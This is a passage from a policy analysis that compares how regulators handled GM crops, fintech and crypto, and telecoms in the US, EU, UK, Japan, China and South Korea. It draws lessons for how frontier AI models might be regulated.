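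The old rules came back into force, and APHIS restarted its earlier procedures between January and March 2025. In May 2026 it asked the public for ideas on a replacement. The stated aims, as quoted by the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, include oversight "proportionate to risk" and a "predictable regulatory pathway to commercialization". The agency wants to use its authority over plant pests, so the weed question may well go unanswered again. A planned rule is titled "Regaining Lost Efficiencies for Products of Biotechnology", according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

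GAO had counted the 2020 rule as implementing one of its recommendations, on regulating crops made without plant pests.

### Health and the environment

The most thorough review of outcomes is *Genetically Engineered Crops: Experiences and Prospects* (2016), from the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. Its committee read more than 900 studies and found no substantiated evidence that food from GM crops was less safe than other food, and no conclusive evidence that the crops had caused environmental problems. It did find that resistant weeds and insects had become a serious farming problem. Weeds had evolved resistance to the weedkiller that farmers sprayed on GM fields. Some insects had evolved resistance to the crops' built-in insecticide, mainly where farmers had not planted enough ordinary crops nearby to slow this down.

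One part of the review comes close to comparing the two legal systems directly. The committee compared long-term trends in cancer, obesity, kidney disease, coeliac disease, autism and food allergy in the United States and Canada, where people had eaten GM food since the mid-1990s, with trends in the United Kingdom and western Europe, where people had eaten very little of it. It found no differences that it could attribute to GM food.

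A comparison of whole countries can only detect large effects, though. Suppose a disease strikes 1 person in 1,000 each year and GM food raised that rate by 5%. A population of 330 million would have 16,500 extra cases a year, and the comparison would miss them because disease rates differ between countries by more than 5% for other reasons. The committee acknowledged that subtle or slow effects are hard to detect and that many of the animal feeding studies were small. A 2017 paper in *PLOS ONE* by Krimsky and Schwab reported that six of the 20 members had financial conflicts of interest that the review had not disclosed. Still, the finding on health is consistent with the six contamination cases, in which the agencies found no harm to people or animals.

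On the available evidence, the stricter system did not make people measurably healthier. It did spare Europe much of the weed problem, because farmers there weren't spraying weedkiller on resistant crops all season. The American agencies had approved the crops behind that problem in the normal way, and most of the damage came from how millions of farmers used them afterwards. In 2008 GAO urged the three agencies to jointly monitor GM crops on the market. The EPA and the FDA replied that no further monitoring was necessary, and USDA replied that its rules did not let it monitor crops it had already released.

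### Gene-edited plants in 2026

Gene editing changes a plant's own DNA at a chosen spot, often without adding anything from another species. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the 2001 directive covered such plants. The directive exempts older methods of causing mutations with chemicals or radiation, but the judges refused to extend that exemption to the new techniques. They reasoned that doing so would undermine the directive's protective objective and the precautionary principle. The directive's stated purpose therefore changed what it covered, and the ruling put gene-edited plants under the full GM rules for years.

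EU legislators have since overridden that result. In June 2026 they adopted Regulation 2026/1388, which entered into force on 16 July with a two-year implementation period (Brunton, 2026, *EU approves New Genomic Techniques for plants*). It mostly applies from 2028, so the old rules still govern most gene-edited plants. The regulation divides these plants into two categories (Lithuania's Ministry of Environment, 2026, *European Parliament adopts new rules on genomic techniques*). Category 1 plants have changes that could also arise in nature or through conventional breeding, and the law will treat them much like ordinary crops once a national authority has verified their status. Category 2 covers all other gene-edited plants, which will still need GM approval, tracing and labelling. Plants engineered to tolerate weedkillers or make a known insecticide, the two traits behind most American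 GM crops, cannot enter Category 1.

The stated aims have changed a lot since 2001. When the Council adopted its position in April, ERA Portal Austria's *Council adopts new rules to boost sustainable and competitive EU food systems* (2026) listed food security, less dependence on imports and a level playing field for European firms, alongside high standards of health and environmental protection.

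The EU has therefore enacted an exemption much like the one that an American judge struck down 18 months earlier. American agencies have to answer the evidence against a new rule in writing or risk losing the rule in court, while a legislature can usually pass a law without doing so. In late 2026 the United States, despite its pro-industry policy, is using rules that date from 1987. Those rules are not strict for gene-edited plants, since many of them contain no plant-pest material and so are not covered.

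### From crops to frontier models

APHIS assesses one plant at a time, and the plant stays the same after approval. A frontier model has thousands of uses that its developer never tested, and the developer may update it every few weeks. A one-off approval is less useful for a product that keeps changing, so the AI Act's continuing duties to evaluate models and report incidents suit AI better.

Damage from crops was also slow. Maize needs a growing season to spread, and in the ProdiGene case inspectors caught the contaminated harvest while it was still in one grain store. An AI model can reach millions of users on the day of its release. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can switch it off faster than food companies could recall taco shells, but once the developer has published the model for download, nobody can get the copies back.

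The good health record of GM food is poor evidence that light regulation works for AI, because it may only show that the crops were safe to begin with. APHIS could lose track of test fields with little harm to the public when the plants in them were harmless. If one of the drug-producing crops had been seriously toxic, the same lapses could have killed people. How much a lenient regulator matters depends on how dangerous the product is, and people disagree about how dangerous frontier models are.

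The audit findings apply more easily to AI. APHIS had legal powers, inspectors and fairly cooperative companies, but it did not know where the fields were. An AI ministry that doesn't know which large models companies are training or using internally would have the same problem, whatever its statute allows it to do. StarLink shows the risk of approving a product for some uses and not others, which AI regulators may be tempted to do. The EPA's condition that only animals eat the maize depended on every farmer, lorry driver and grain store keeping it separate, and it failed after about two years.

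## What happened when financial regulators were told to foster innovation?

Financial products resemble frontier models more than maize does. A company can launch one online, change it within weeks and sign up a million customers before any official has looked at it. Since 2015, Britain, Japan, China and the United States have each passed laws or issued policies meant partly to help financial technology grow. Critics often predict a cycle in which a government promotes an industry, a scandal ruins its customers, and regulators then become strict. China went through almost exactly this cycle with peer-to-peer lending, but the other three countries did not.

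### Supervised trials in London

In November 2015, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how British financial firms treat their customers, announced the world's first regulatory sandbox, which was for financial products. One of the FCA's main aims was to attract investment to fintech start-ups.

*Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) describes how the FCA's sandbox works. A company must show that its product is a genuine innovation that would benefit British consumers, and that it has safeguards and a way to compensate customers if something goes wrong. If the FCA accepts it, the company gets a case officer and a restricted licence, sells to a limited number of customers for six months, and then files a report. Many go on to apply for a full licence. The FCA accepted 118 companies in five groups between November 2016 and April 2019.

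The study tracked how much money British fintech companies raised between 2014 and mid-2019. The FCA chose the more innovative companies for its sandbox, so the researchers compared companies that had already entered with companies accepted later, rather than with all other companies. Entering the sandbox increased the capital companies raised over the next two years by 14% to 15%. The researchers also matched sandbox companies with outside companies of similar age, industry and location, with chief executives of the same gender, and found an increase of 15.1%, or about $700,000. The probability of raising any money rose by 50%. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the study, found that sandbox companies were also more likely to survive and to file patents.

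Most of the extra money arrived in the first two quarters after a company entered the sandbox, and the effect was small and statistically insignificant after a year. Cornelli and colleagues interpret this as a sign that investors learned something about a company's quality as soon as the FCA accepted it. The gains were larger for small and young companies, which investors find hard to judge. They were smaller where the chief executive had a background in financial law and presumably needed less help from the case officer. If so, the sandbox helped start-ups raise money only because investors trusted the FCA to turn weak applicants away.

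The researchers could not test whether customers were better or worse off, because the sandbox was too new. *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) also studied the British scheme and found benefits that spilled over to other companies. By then 57 countries had sandboxes, and the best evidence for them was about how well they promoted an industry. The effect of the EU's AI sandboxes on funding will likewise be easier to measure than their effect on safety.

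### A growth objective for the FCA

In August 2023 the FCA gained a new objective, the closest thing in British law to a promotional purpose clause. According to the FCA's *Our secondary objective*, it must facilitate the international competitiveness and medium- to long-term growth of the UK economy, "including in particular the financial services sector". The objective ranks below consumer protection, market integrity and competition, and the FCA has to advance it only "so far as reasonably possible".

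The enforcement record for the year before the objective and the three years after it comes from the FCA and two law firms' publications, A&O Shearman's *The results are in* and a note by HSF Kramer. An "operation" is one case, which may involve several firms or people.

| Year to March | Operations opened | Operations closed | Still open | Fines | Total fined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022/23 | 35 | 38 | 224 | 24 | £199.3m |
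| 2023/24 | 25 | 60 | 188 | 12 | £42.6m |
| 2024/25 | 23 | 81 | 130 | 29 | £186.4m |
| 2025/26 | 33 | 36 | 127 | 25 | £129.0m |

The large drop in fines in 2023/24 is weak evidence that the objective made the FCA lenient. The average investigation lasted 2.8 years in 2022/23, so most of the fines in the next two years came from cases that the FCA had opened before the objective existed. The number of new operations is a better sign of what officials currently want. It fell by about a third over two years and then nearly recovered in 2025/26, when new cases about the treatment of consumers rose from 2 to 12.

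The fall had also started earlier. The FCA opened 190 investigations in 2021/22 and 100 in 2022/23, counting each firm or person separately (Oladipupo, 2023, *'A Lighter Regulatory Touch'?*). The agency replied that its approach was unchanged. Parliament was already debating the growth objective by then, so officials may have anticipated it. But new heads of enforcement also arrived in spring 2023 and began clearing old cases. According to a Financial Times report cited in an article on Mondaq, the FCA has closed around 100 investigations without action since 2023 to concentrate on fewer, more important ones.

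The FCA says its promotional objective applies to rules, guidance and general policies, not to individual enforcement decisions. This leaves considerable room for the objective to affect enforcement, since a decision to run fewer investigations looks like a general policy. The FCA also argues that "effective enforcement supports growth", so it can cite the objective as a reason to impose fines.

The objective has had a clearer effect on the complaints the FCA must answer. In December 2024 the Prime Minister wrote to regulators asking for ideas on growth, and in June 2025 a House of Lords committee published a report on how the FCA was pursuing the objective. A year later the FCA replied with measures that included lighter reporting duties and more streamlined supervision, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA and PRA report on progress in advancing secondary competitiveness* (2026). If the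 objective weakens consumer protection, it will probably do so through these rule changes, and the effect would not appear in the fines table for years.

Neither the sandbox nor the growth objective has led to a scandal so far. The best-known recent failure, the collapse of London Capital & Finance in January 2019, came before the objective. The firm, which the FCA had authorised, owed about £237 million to some 11,600 people, and an independent inquiry found that the FCA had not supervised it properly.

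### Coincheck and the powers Japan already had

Mt. Gox, a Tokyo crypto exchange where people bought and stored digital currencies, was the world's largest when it lost bitcoin worth about 48 billion yen in 2014. Japan's parliament responded by adding rules for such exchanges to the Payment Services Act, whose stated purposes include both protecting users and promoting payment services.

Under the new rules, exchanges had to register and submit annual reports, and Japan's Financial Services Agency (FSA) could inspect them and order them to improve (The Japan Times, 2023). From April 2017, exchanges also had to keep customers' assets separate from their own (FSA, 2026).

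On 26 January 2018, thieves took digital coins worth about 58 billion yen from the exchange Coincheck. The exchange had kept the coins in a "hot wallet", which is connected to the internet, without requiring the extra signatures that would have made theft harder. Coincheck had not yet registered. Exchanges already in business could keep operating while the FSA considered their applications, and the agency knew of flaws in Coincheck's systems before the theft, according to the Oman Observer's *Japan's regulator conducts spot inspection on Coincheck*.

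Japan's FSA issued an improvement order three days after the theft and began an on-site inspection on 2 February, without waiting for the report due from Coincheck by the 13th. The inspection relied on an article of the Payment Services Act that had been in force since 2017. Taro Aso, the minister in charge, still spoke of balancing "user protection and user convenience" in the FSA's *Press Conference by Taro Aso, Deputy Prime Minister, Minister of Finance* (2018).

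*FSA Weekly Review No.285* (2018) records that the regional bureaus of Japan's FSA took action against seven exchanges on 8 March. Five, including Coincheck, received improvement orders. Two smaller ones, FSHO and Bit Station, also had to suspend business for a month. BloombergQuint's *Japan Expands Cryptocurrency Crackdown After Coincheck Hack* reports that Bit Station and two other unregistered exchanges withdrew their applications to register. Coincheck repaid its customers about 46 billion yen from its own money. The brokerage group Monex bought Coincheck that spring, and the FSA registered the exchange in January 2019.

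The FSA had lacked a specific rule on storage, and parliament added one in a 2019 amendment. Jones Day's *Japan Legal Update* (2019) describes the amendment's main objective as tightening regulation. Since May 2020, exchanges have had to keep customers' cash in trust and at least 95% of customers' crypto in "cold wallets", which are not connected to the internet. An exchange must match any customer crypto left in hot wallets with an equal amount of its own in cold storage. For example, an exchange with 5 customer bitcoins in a hot wallet must hold another 5 of its own in reserve, according to the finance blog Moneyness (2022).

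### Customers of FTX Japan

FTX, one of the world's largest crypto exchanges, went bankrupt on 11 November 2022 after misusing billions of dollars of customers' money, and its Japanese subsidiary was part of the same bankruptcy. Four days later, Japan's finance minister, Shunichi Suzuki, said that Japanese law required the subsidiary to keep customers' assets separate from its own, and that an administrative order now required it to keep its assets in Japan (FSA, *Press Conference by SUZUKI Shunichi, Minister of Finance*, 2022).

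FTX Japan reopened withdrawals on 21 February 2023 (The Block, *FTX Japan to resume crypto and fiat withdrawals on Feb. 21*, 2023). It was the first FTX unit to do so, a little over three months after the collapse. Customers of the main exchange waited until February 2025 for the first payments, which the bankruptcy estate calculated at November 2022 prices. Bitcoin had risen more than fivefold by then, so a Japanese customer who withdrew bitcoin and kept it did far better than a foreign customer who got a full cash refund.

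Much of the credit goes to the rules, but FTX Japan was also an unusual subsidiary. FTX had bought it in 2022 as Liquid, an existing Japanese exchange with its own systems, and customers withdrew their money through Liquid's website. FTX Japan also had about 10 billion yen more in assets than in debts, according to BNN Bloomberg (2023). Digital Surge, an Australian exchange with around 30,000 customers, offers a limited comparison. It had kept a significant part of its customers' money on FTX and went into administration.

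Japan's strict rules have not stopped theft. In May 2024 thieves took about 48 billion yen in bitcoin from the registered exchange DMM Bitcoin, nearly as much as Coincheck had lost. DMM Bitcoin's parent group paid to replace the bitcoin, and the exchange later closed and transferred its customers to a competitor. The rules did much more to get customers their money back than to prevent theft.

Japan's strict rules have not ended its promotion of crypto either. In July 2026 parliament classified crypto as a financial product, which brings it under securities law, and moved toward cutting the top tax rate on crypto gains from 55% to about 20%, according to The Block's *Japan passes key bill recognizing crypto as financial product, lowering tax rate* (2026).

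### China's peer-to-peer lenders

Peer-to-peer platforms are websites that match individual lenders with people or small firms that want to borrow. In July 2015 China's central bank and nine other agencies issued guidance on "promoting the healthy development" of internet finance, the same phrase that opens the 2023 measures on generative AI. The guidance encouraged platforms to innovate and made the banking regulator responsible for peer-to-peer lending. Platforms were to act only as intermediaries, without guaranteeing loans or raising funds illegally.

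Ezubao, a platform launched in 2014, was already defrauding investors. It offered high returns on projects that were nearly all fake and paid earlier investors with money from later ones. By the time police closed it in December 2015, it had taken more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.6 billion) from around 900,000 people. In 2017 a court sentenced its founder to life in prison under criminal provisions on fraudulent fundraising that were much older than the guidance.

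The police could therefore punish fraud once it came to light, but the banking regulator had no detailed rules for checking platforms beforehand until August 2016. The new rules required platforms to keep customers' money with a bank, register with the local authorities, and limit each person's borrowing to 200,000 yuan per platform and 1 million yuan in total. The regulator gave platforms a year to comply, and the authorities then extended the deadline into 2018. Many platforms had secretly pooled investors' money and could not comply without admitting that some of it was gone. When the economy slowed in the summer of 2018, investors tried to withdraw their money, and well over a hundred platforms failed in July alone.

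The authorities then gave up on regulating the industry and closed it. About 5,000 platforms had operated at the peak, by the banking regulator's count, and by mid-November 2020 there were none. In August 2020 the regulator's chairman, Guo Shuqing, said investors were still owed more than 800 billion yuan (about $115 billion), 16 times the amount lost in the Ezubao fraud. The grace period may have increased the losses, because platforms that were already insolvent kept taking deposits before the deadline. It probably also spared some honest platforms from a sudden panic, and the totals don't show which effect was larger.

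### China's crypto ban

China had strict rules on crypto for years before banning it. In 2013 the central bank barred banks from handling bitcoin, and in 2017 regulators closed domestic exchanges. In May 2021 the government announced a crackdown on bitcoin mining, the energy-intensive computing that processes transactions and earns new coins. That September ten agencies declared all crypto business illegal. Officials cited financial risk, crime and energy use, and no single scandal comparable to Ezubao prompted the ban.

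Researchers at the University of Cambridge estimate where mining happens from the internet addresses of miners in cooperating "pools", groups that share their earnings. They estimate that China had about 46% of the world's mining power in April 2021, none in July and August, 22% in September, and about 21% in January 2022. Mines can't close and reopen that fast, so miners probably hid their locations during the summer and then stopped doing so, as the Cambridge team suggested. In late 2025, the data firm Hashrate Index put China's share at about 14%.

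The ban therefore cut China's share of mining by more than half at once and by about two thirds over four years, but it did not end it. A small mine is easy to hide, and local officials in regions with surplus electricity have some reason not to look for one. Exchanges found it harder to keep operating, because they needed banks and customers.

### The GENIUS Act

Congress gave its law on stablecoins one of the most promotional titles in this group, the Guiding and Establishing National Innovation for U.S. Stablecoins Act, or GENIUS Act. Stablecoins are digital tokens meant to keep a constant value, usually one dollar. President Trump signed the act in July 2025.

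The law's operative provisions are mostly restrictions. Only approved companies may issue stablecoins in the United States. An issuer must hold at least a dollar of safe assets, such as cash, bank deposits or very short-term government debt, for every dollar of coins, and cannot freely lend those assets out. An accounting firm must examine the reserves every month, and the chief executive and chief financial officer must certify the figures, with criminal penalties if they knowingly certify false ones. If the company fails, coin holders have priority over its other creditors. Anyone who issues a stablecoin without permission risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation and five years in prison.

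One of the act's strictest rules, a ban on paying interest to holders, has little to do with whether stablecoins are safe. Banks wanted the ban because they feared customers would move deposits into the coins. The act is lenient about the type of coin that caused the largest loss, ordering only a study of it. TerraUSD, a coin of this type that relied on a linked token instead of dollar reserves, collapsed in May 2022 and wiped out about $40 billion.

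American authorities had some powers over stablecoins before the GENIUS Act. In 2021 the commodities regulator fined Tether, the largest issuer, $41 million for claiming that dollars fully backed its coins. This was true on only 27.6% of the days in a 26-month period the regulator examined. The securities regulator sued the company behind TerraUSD for fraud and won a settlement of about $4.5 billion. New York State could license issuers and set reserve rules for them. But no federal agency could set reserve rules for every issuer in advance, and the act fills that gap.

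The act gave regulators until July 2026 to write the detailed rules. The FDIC, which insures bank deposits, proposed rules for applications in December 2025, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, proposed a much longer set in February 2026. The OCC's draft would tighten the interest ban by presuming that an issuer was breaking it if a related company paid holders a yield by arrangement with the issuer. The act's title evidently did not keep the OCC from proposing a strict interpretation. The act takes effect by 18 January 2027 at the latest, so it has no real enforcement record yet.

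### Promotion, scandal, severity

| Case | Promotional step | Scandal | Powers the authorities already had | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **UK** | Sandbox, 2015; growth objective, 2023 | None linked to either | Licensing, investigation, unlimited fines | Fewer new cases, then a partial recovery |
| **Japan** | 2017 registration law, in an act that also promotes payment services | Mt. Gox before it, Coincheck after it | Registration, inspection, improvement and suspension orders | Inspections within a week; storage rules from 2020 |
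| **China, peer-to-peer** | 2015 guidance | Ezubao, then mass failures in 2018 | Criminal law on fundraising, but no detailed supervision | Rules in 2016, closure by 2020 |
| **US** | GENIUS Act, 2025 | Tether and TerraUSD, both before the act | Fraud and false-statement cases, state licences | Strict reserve rules under a promotional title |

Only the Chinese lenders went through promotion, scandal and strict regulation in that order, though the largest fraud started a year before the guidance. In Japan and the United States, the scandal came first, and lawmakers responded by combining promotion with strict rules. Britain has had promotion without a scandal, but its growth objective is only three years old. China's crypto ban followed neither promotion nor a scandal. The cycle also looks more common than it is because people remember the industries that collapsed and rarely write about promotional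 policies that ended quietly.

Before each of these scandals, the authorities already had enough legal power to punish wrongdoing. Their ability to act beforehand varied a lot, and registration seems to have mattered most. The FSA knew which exchanges existed, so within a week of the Coincheck theft it could order all of them to report. By early March it had inspected and disciplined several. China's banking regulator faced thousands of platforms that had never had to register with it, and many of them were insolvent by the time it found out.

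Japan's AI act has no register, although its aim of promoting AI did not rule one out. The Payment Services Act also aims to promote an industry, and parliament still gave the FSA the power to inspect and suspend that industry's companies, but only after Mt. Gox had lost its customers' bitcoin.

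## What did telecoms regulators do with laws written to promote the industry?

Unlike nuclear power and aviation, American telecoms has a promotional statute whose relevant wording stayed the same while the regulator changed course several times. The *Telecommunications Act of 1996* opens with the aim "to promote competition and reduce regulation". Under that act, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has imposed strict rules on internet providers, repealed them and imposed them again. In South Korea, by contrast, parliament kept the title of the Network Act, which includes the word "promotion", but rewrote much of the rest.

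### Two kinds of service

Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic the same, whoever sends it. Its supporters worry, for example, that a cable company will slow down a video site that competes with its own television channels, or charge websites for faster delivery.

The 1996 Act has no provision on net neutrality, but it divides services into two categories. A company that sells a "telecommunications service", such as an ordinary phone line, is a common carrier. It must serve anyone who makes a reasonable request, at fair prices and without unjust discrimination. A company that sells an "information service" has none of these duties. When Congress wrote the definitions, most people used one company's phone line to dial into another company's internet service. Broadband providers usually sell the connection and the internet service together, and the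 definitions don't make clear which category the combination belongs in.

In 2002 the FCC decided that cable broadband was an information service. The Supreme Court upheld this in 2005 under the *Chevron* doctrine, which required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law.

The Act also contains two provisions on promoting the internet, which the courts treated very differently. Section 230 declares a policy of promoting the internet's continued development and keeping its market "unfettered by Federal or State regulation". Section 706 instructs the FCC to encourage broadband deployment.

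### Comcast and the statement of policy

In 2007 customers of Comcast, a large cable company, discovered that it was interfering with file-sharing programs. The FCC ruled in 2008 that this violated federal policy and ordered Comcast to disclose how it would manage its network. Comcast complied but challenged the order in court.

No provision gave the FCC express power over how internet providers manage traffic, so the FCC relied on a general clause that lets it take actions "necessary in the execution of its functions". Courts accept this "ancillary" power if the subject is communication by wire or radio and the action helps the FCC carry out a responsibility that Congress has given it. To meet the second condition, the FCC pointed mainly to the policy in section 230 and to the 1934 law that created it, whose opening section sets the goal of fast, efficient service across the country at reasonable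 charges.

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, annulled the Federal Communications Commission's (FCC's) order against Comcast. In *Comcast Corporation v. FCC*, Judge Tatel (2010) wrote, "Policy statements are just that—statements of policy." If a statute's stated aim alone created a responsibility, the FCC could impose almost any rule on internet providers. The FCC's lawyer had told the judges that the same reasoning might one day support controls on the price of internet access.

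Tatel left purpose clauses the smaller role of helping to define powers that other provisions grant. For instance, the FCC has an express power to keep phone charges "just and reasonable", and must consider the aim of nationwide service when doing so. In 1968 the Supreme Court had even let the FCC regulate cable television, which the law did not mention, because cable threatened the local broadcasting that the FCC did have power to regulate.

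### Verizon and the instruction to encourage

The FCC tried again in December 2010 with rules that required internet providers to disclose how they managed traffic and barred them from blocking lawful websites. The rules also barred home broadband providers from discriminating unreasonably between websites.

The legal basis this time was section 706. Section 230 describes a policy, but under section 706 the FCC "shall encourage" broadband, using a list of tools that ends with "other regulating methods that remove barriers to infrastructure investment". The FCC must also "take immediate action" if it finds that broadband isn't reaching all Americans quickly enough.

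In 1998 the FCC had ruled that section 706(a), the instruction to encourage broadband, gave it no independent power, so it had to explain why it now thought otherwise. It had also found five times in a row that broadband was spreading fast enough, so its duty to act had not applied. In July 2010, three months after losing to Comcast, it raised the minimum speed that counted as broadband from 200 kilobits to 4 megabits per second. By the new standard, 14 to 24 million Americans had no access, and the duty applied.

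In *Verizon v. Federal Communications Commission* (2014), the D.C. Circuit called the timing of the FCC's finding "certainly suspicious" but accepted the finding. It also accepted the FCC's argument that restricting internet providers would promote broadband. The FCC reasoned that open networks encourage people to create new online services, which make customers want faster connections, and that this demand leads providers to invest. Verizon mocked this as a "triple-cushion shot". The court replied that such a shot counts the same as any other in billiards, and noted that Verizon had described much the same cycle in its comments to the FCC.

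A clause about encouraging an industry therefore gave the FCC power to restrict companies in that industry. The court limited this power to rules that governed communication by wire or radio and would help broadband to spread. Laurence Silberman, the D.C. Circuit judge who dissented in part, agreed that section 706 granted power but thought it came nowhere near authorising these rules.

The FCC still lost most of the case. It had kept broadband classified as an information service, and the law forbids it to treat information services as common carriers. The court decided that the rules on blocking and discrimination did this and struck them down, but left the disclosure rule in place. The Benton Institute's *A Troubling New Legal Standard for Section 706* nevertheless called the ruling a significant victory for the FCC because it greatly expanded the agency's authority over broadband.

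### Opposite orders under one text

| Order | FCC majority | Category of broadband | Main rules | Result in court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2010** | Democratic | Information | Disclosure, no blocking, no unreasonable discrimination | Only disclosure survived, 2014 |
| **2015** | Democratic | Telecommunications | No blocking, slowing or paid priority | Upheld, 2016 |
| **2017** | Republican | Information | Disclosure | Mostly upheld, 2019 |
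| **2024** | Democratic | Telecommunications | Largely the 2015 rules | Struck down, 2025 |

The FCC has five members, and the president's party normally holds three of the seats. All four orders passed 3–2 along party lines. Party predicts the FCC's position far better than the Act's wording, which was the same every time. Party is not quite a perfect predictor, since a Republican chairman and two Democrats had adopted the order against Comcast in 2008.

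The courts did little to stop the swings before 2025. The D.C. Circuit upheld the 2015 order in *United States Telecom Ass'n v. Federal Communications Commission* and most of its repeal in *Mozilla Corp. v. FCC* (2019). In *Mozilla*, it also accepted the FCC's return to its old view that section 706 gave it no power to regulate. The same court had thus approved opposite readings of section 706 within six years. *Chevron* allowed this because courts applying it decided whether the agency's reading was reasonable, not whether it was the best one.

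The reasons for the rules also changed. The FCC's *Safeguarding and Securing the Open Internet* (2024) relied heavily on national security and public safety, and ordered five companies linked to the Chinese state to stop providing broadband in the United States. The commission chose not to use many of its common-carrier powers, including price regulation. *FCC Reinstates Net Neutrality Rules* (2024), a note by the law firm Wiley, describes the order as largely a return to the 2015 policy. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Brendan Carr* (2024) quotes the "unfettered" policy to argue against the order.

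By the time the order reached a court, the Supreme Court had overruled *Chevron*, so judges had to find the best reading of the statute themselves. In *In re MCP No. 185* (2025), the Sixth Circuit held that broadband is an information service. The Act defines such a service as offering the "capability" to do things like retrieve information, and the judges thought an internet provider plainly offers that capability when it connects a customer to Netflix or Google.

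They then turned to the policy in section 230, reasoning that it would be strange for Congress to declare a free market for the internet and impose common-carrier duties on internet providers in the same bill. The Comcast ruling had left policy statements this supporting role. The policy probably did not decide the case, since most of the argument rested on the definitions and the FCC's own practice before 2015. It also hadn't persuaded Judge Srinivasan, who argued in the D.C. Circuit's *United States Telecom Assoc. v. FCC* (2017) that Congress clearly gave the FCC authority to impose such rules.

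The full Sixth Circuit refused to rehear the case in March 2025, and that August the rules' supporters decided not to go to the Supreme Court (Law360's *In re* case page). The FCC now has no general role in regulating broadband unless Congress acts (Inside Global Tech's *Sixth Circuit Strikes Down FCC Net Neutrality Rules* (2025)). State net neutrality laws remain in force (Broadband Breakfast's *Sixth Circuit Tosses Net Neutrality*), so a provider in California still has to obey that state's rules. The next Democratic majority at the FCC will find it much harder to restore national rules.

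Despite all the litigation, the FCC punished very few companies. In its best-known case, it proposed in June 2015 to fine AT&T $100 million, after the company had slowed down customers on "unlimited" data plans. The case rested on the 2010 disclosure rule, which had survived in court, and the FCC had not collected the money when Republicans took control in January 2017. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces general consumer law, obtained $60 million from AT&T over the same practice in 2019. Internet providers rarely blocked websites outright, with or without the rules, so there is little evidence of how the FCC's changes of position affected customers.

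### South Korea's Network Act

South Korea's statute is the Act on Promotion of Information and Communications Network Utilization and Information Protection, usually called the Network Act. It began in 1986 as a law to spread computer networks, and parliament added "information protection" to the title in 2001. Its purposes under Article 1 are to promote the use of networks, protect users, and create conditions for sound and safe use.

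The strictest rule that parliament put into this law required large websites, from July 2007, to verify the identity of anyone who wanted to post, usually with a national registration number. The government hoped that people would write fewer abusive comments if the authorities could trace them. At first the rule covered portals with more than 300,000 visitors a day and news sites with more than 200,000. In 2009 the government lowered the threshold to 100,000, which brought in YouTube. Google avoided checking names by switching off uploads and comments for users who had set their country to South Korea.

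The rule did little to reduce abuse. The Korea Communications Commission (KCC), which regulated broadcasting and online services, found that the share of malicious comments fell from 13.9% by about one percentage point in the first year. Meanwhile, websites were collecting registration numbers that thieves wanted. In July 2011, hackers stole data on about 35 million users of the portal Nate and the social network Cyworld.

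On 23 August 2012 the Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the rule in a case brought by internet users and the online newspaper *Media Today*. The judges accepted that a healthier online culture was a legitimate aim, but ruled that the means went too far because the authorities could already trace offenders through internet addresses and have posts deleted, and victims could sue. They found no evidence that illegal posts had fallen significantly, and noted that stored identity data could leak and that users had moved to foreign websites. The loss of users ran against the law's aim, stated in Article 1, of promoting network use, but the judges based their decision on constitutional rights to free expression and control of personal data rather than on that aim.

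Other content rules remain, and very few of them promote network use. Under Article 44-2, people who say a post violates their privacy or defames them can ask a website to remove it, and the site can hide a disputed post for up to 30 days. Article 44-7 bans several kinds of illegal content, including obscene material and posts that violate the National Security Act. Online defamation can bring up to three years in prison if the statement is true and up to seven if it is false. In December 2025 parliament added a surcharge of up to KRW 1 billion for repeatedly spreading information that a court has found illegal or false.

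The security duties matter more to telecoms companies. They must take protective measures, appoint a security chief, report a hack within 24 hours of discovering it and, if they are large, obtain a security certificate. MSIT, the science ministry that enforces the AI Basic Act, also enforces the reporting duty. The maximum fine for failing to report is KRW 30 million (about $20,000), the same as the maximum under the AI Basic Act.

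### Which laws the Korean fines came from

Korean authorities have often fined telecoms companies, but they rarely used the Network Act for the largest fines. The table includes Interpark, an online retailer, because its case shows how the Network Act changed.

| Year | Company | Conduct | Statute | Amount (KRW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2013** | SK Telecom, KT, LG Uplus | Illegal phone subsidies | Telecommunications Business Act | 106.4 billion |
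| **2014** | KT | Leak of data on about 9.8 million customers | Network Act | 85 million |
| **2016** | Interpark | Leak of data on about 25 million users | Network Act | 4.5 billion |
| **2020** | SK Telecom, KT, LG Uplus | Illegal phone subsidies | Mobile Device Distribution Improvement Act | 51.2 billion |
| **2023** | SK Telecom, KT, LG Uplus | Exaggerated 5G speeds | Fair Labeling and Advertising Act | 33.6 billion |
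| **2023** | LG Uplus | Leak of data on about 300,000 customers | Personal Information Protection Act | 6.8 billion |
| **2025** | SK Telecom, KT, LG Uplus | Collusion over customers switching networks | Monopoly Regulation and Fair Trade Act | 114 billion, as announced |
| **2025** | SK Telecom | Leak of data on about 23 million customers | Personal Information Protection Act | 134.8 billion |

KT's fine in 2014 was small because the Network Act then capped the surcharge for a leak at KRW 100 million, however large the company. The fine came to about 9 won per affected customer, and the courts later cancelled most of it. Parliament amended the act in 2014, after a series of leaks, to allow surcharges of up to 3% of the revenue connected with the violation. The act kept the word "promotion" in its title throughout, but the change let the KCC fine Interpark more than 50 times as much as KT.

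In January 2020 South Korea's parliament voted to move the rules on personal data to the Personal Information Protection Act, under an independent commission with no industry to promote, effective that August. SK Telecom's fine in 2025 was about 5,800 won per customer, more than 600 times KT's rate. The change of regulator doesn't fully explain the difference, because in 2023 parliament had again changed how the commission calculates fines, and hackers had taken data that could help someone copy a customer's SIM card. SK Telecom sued in January 2026 to have the fine cancelled.

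Under the Network Act, SK Telecom faced only a fine of up to KRW 30 million for reporting the hack late. Investigators also found that the company had discovered malware on some of its servers in 2022 and had not reported it.

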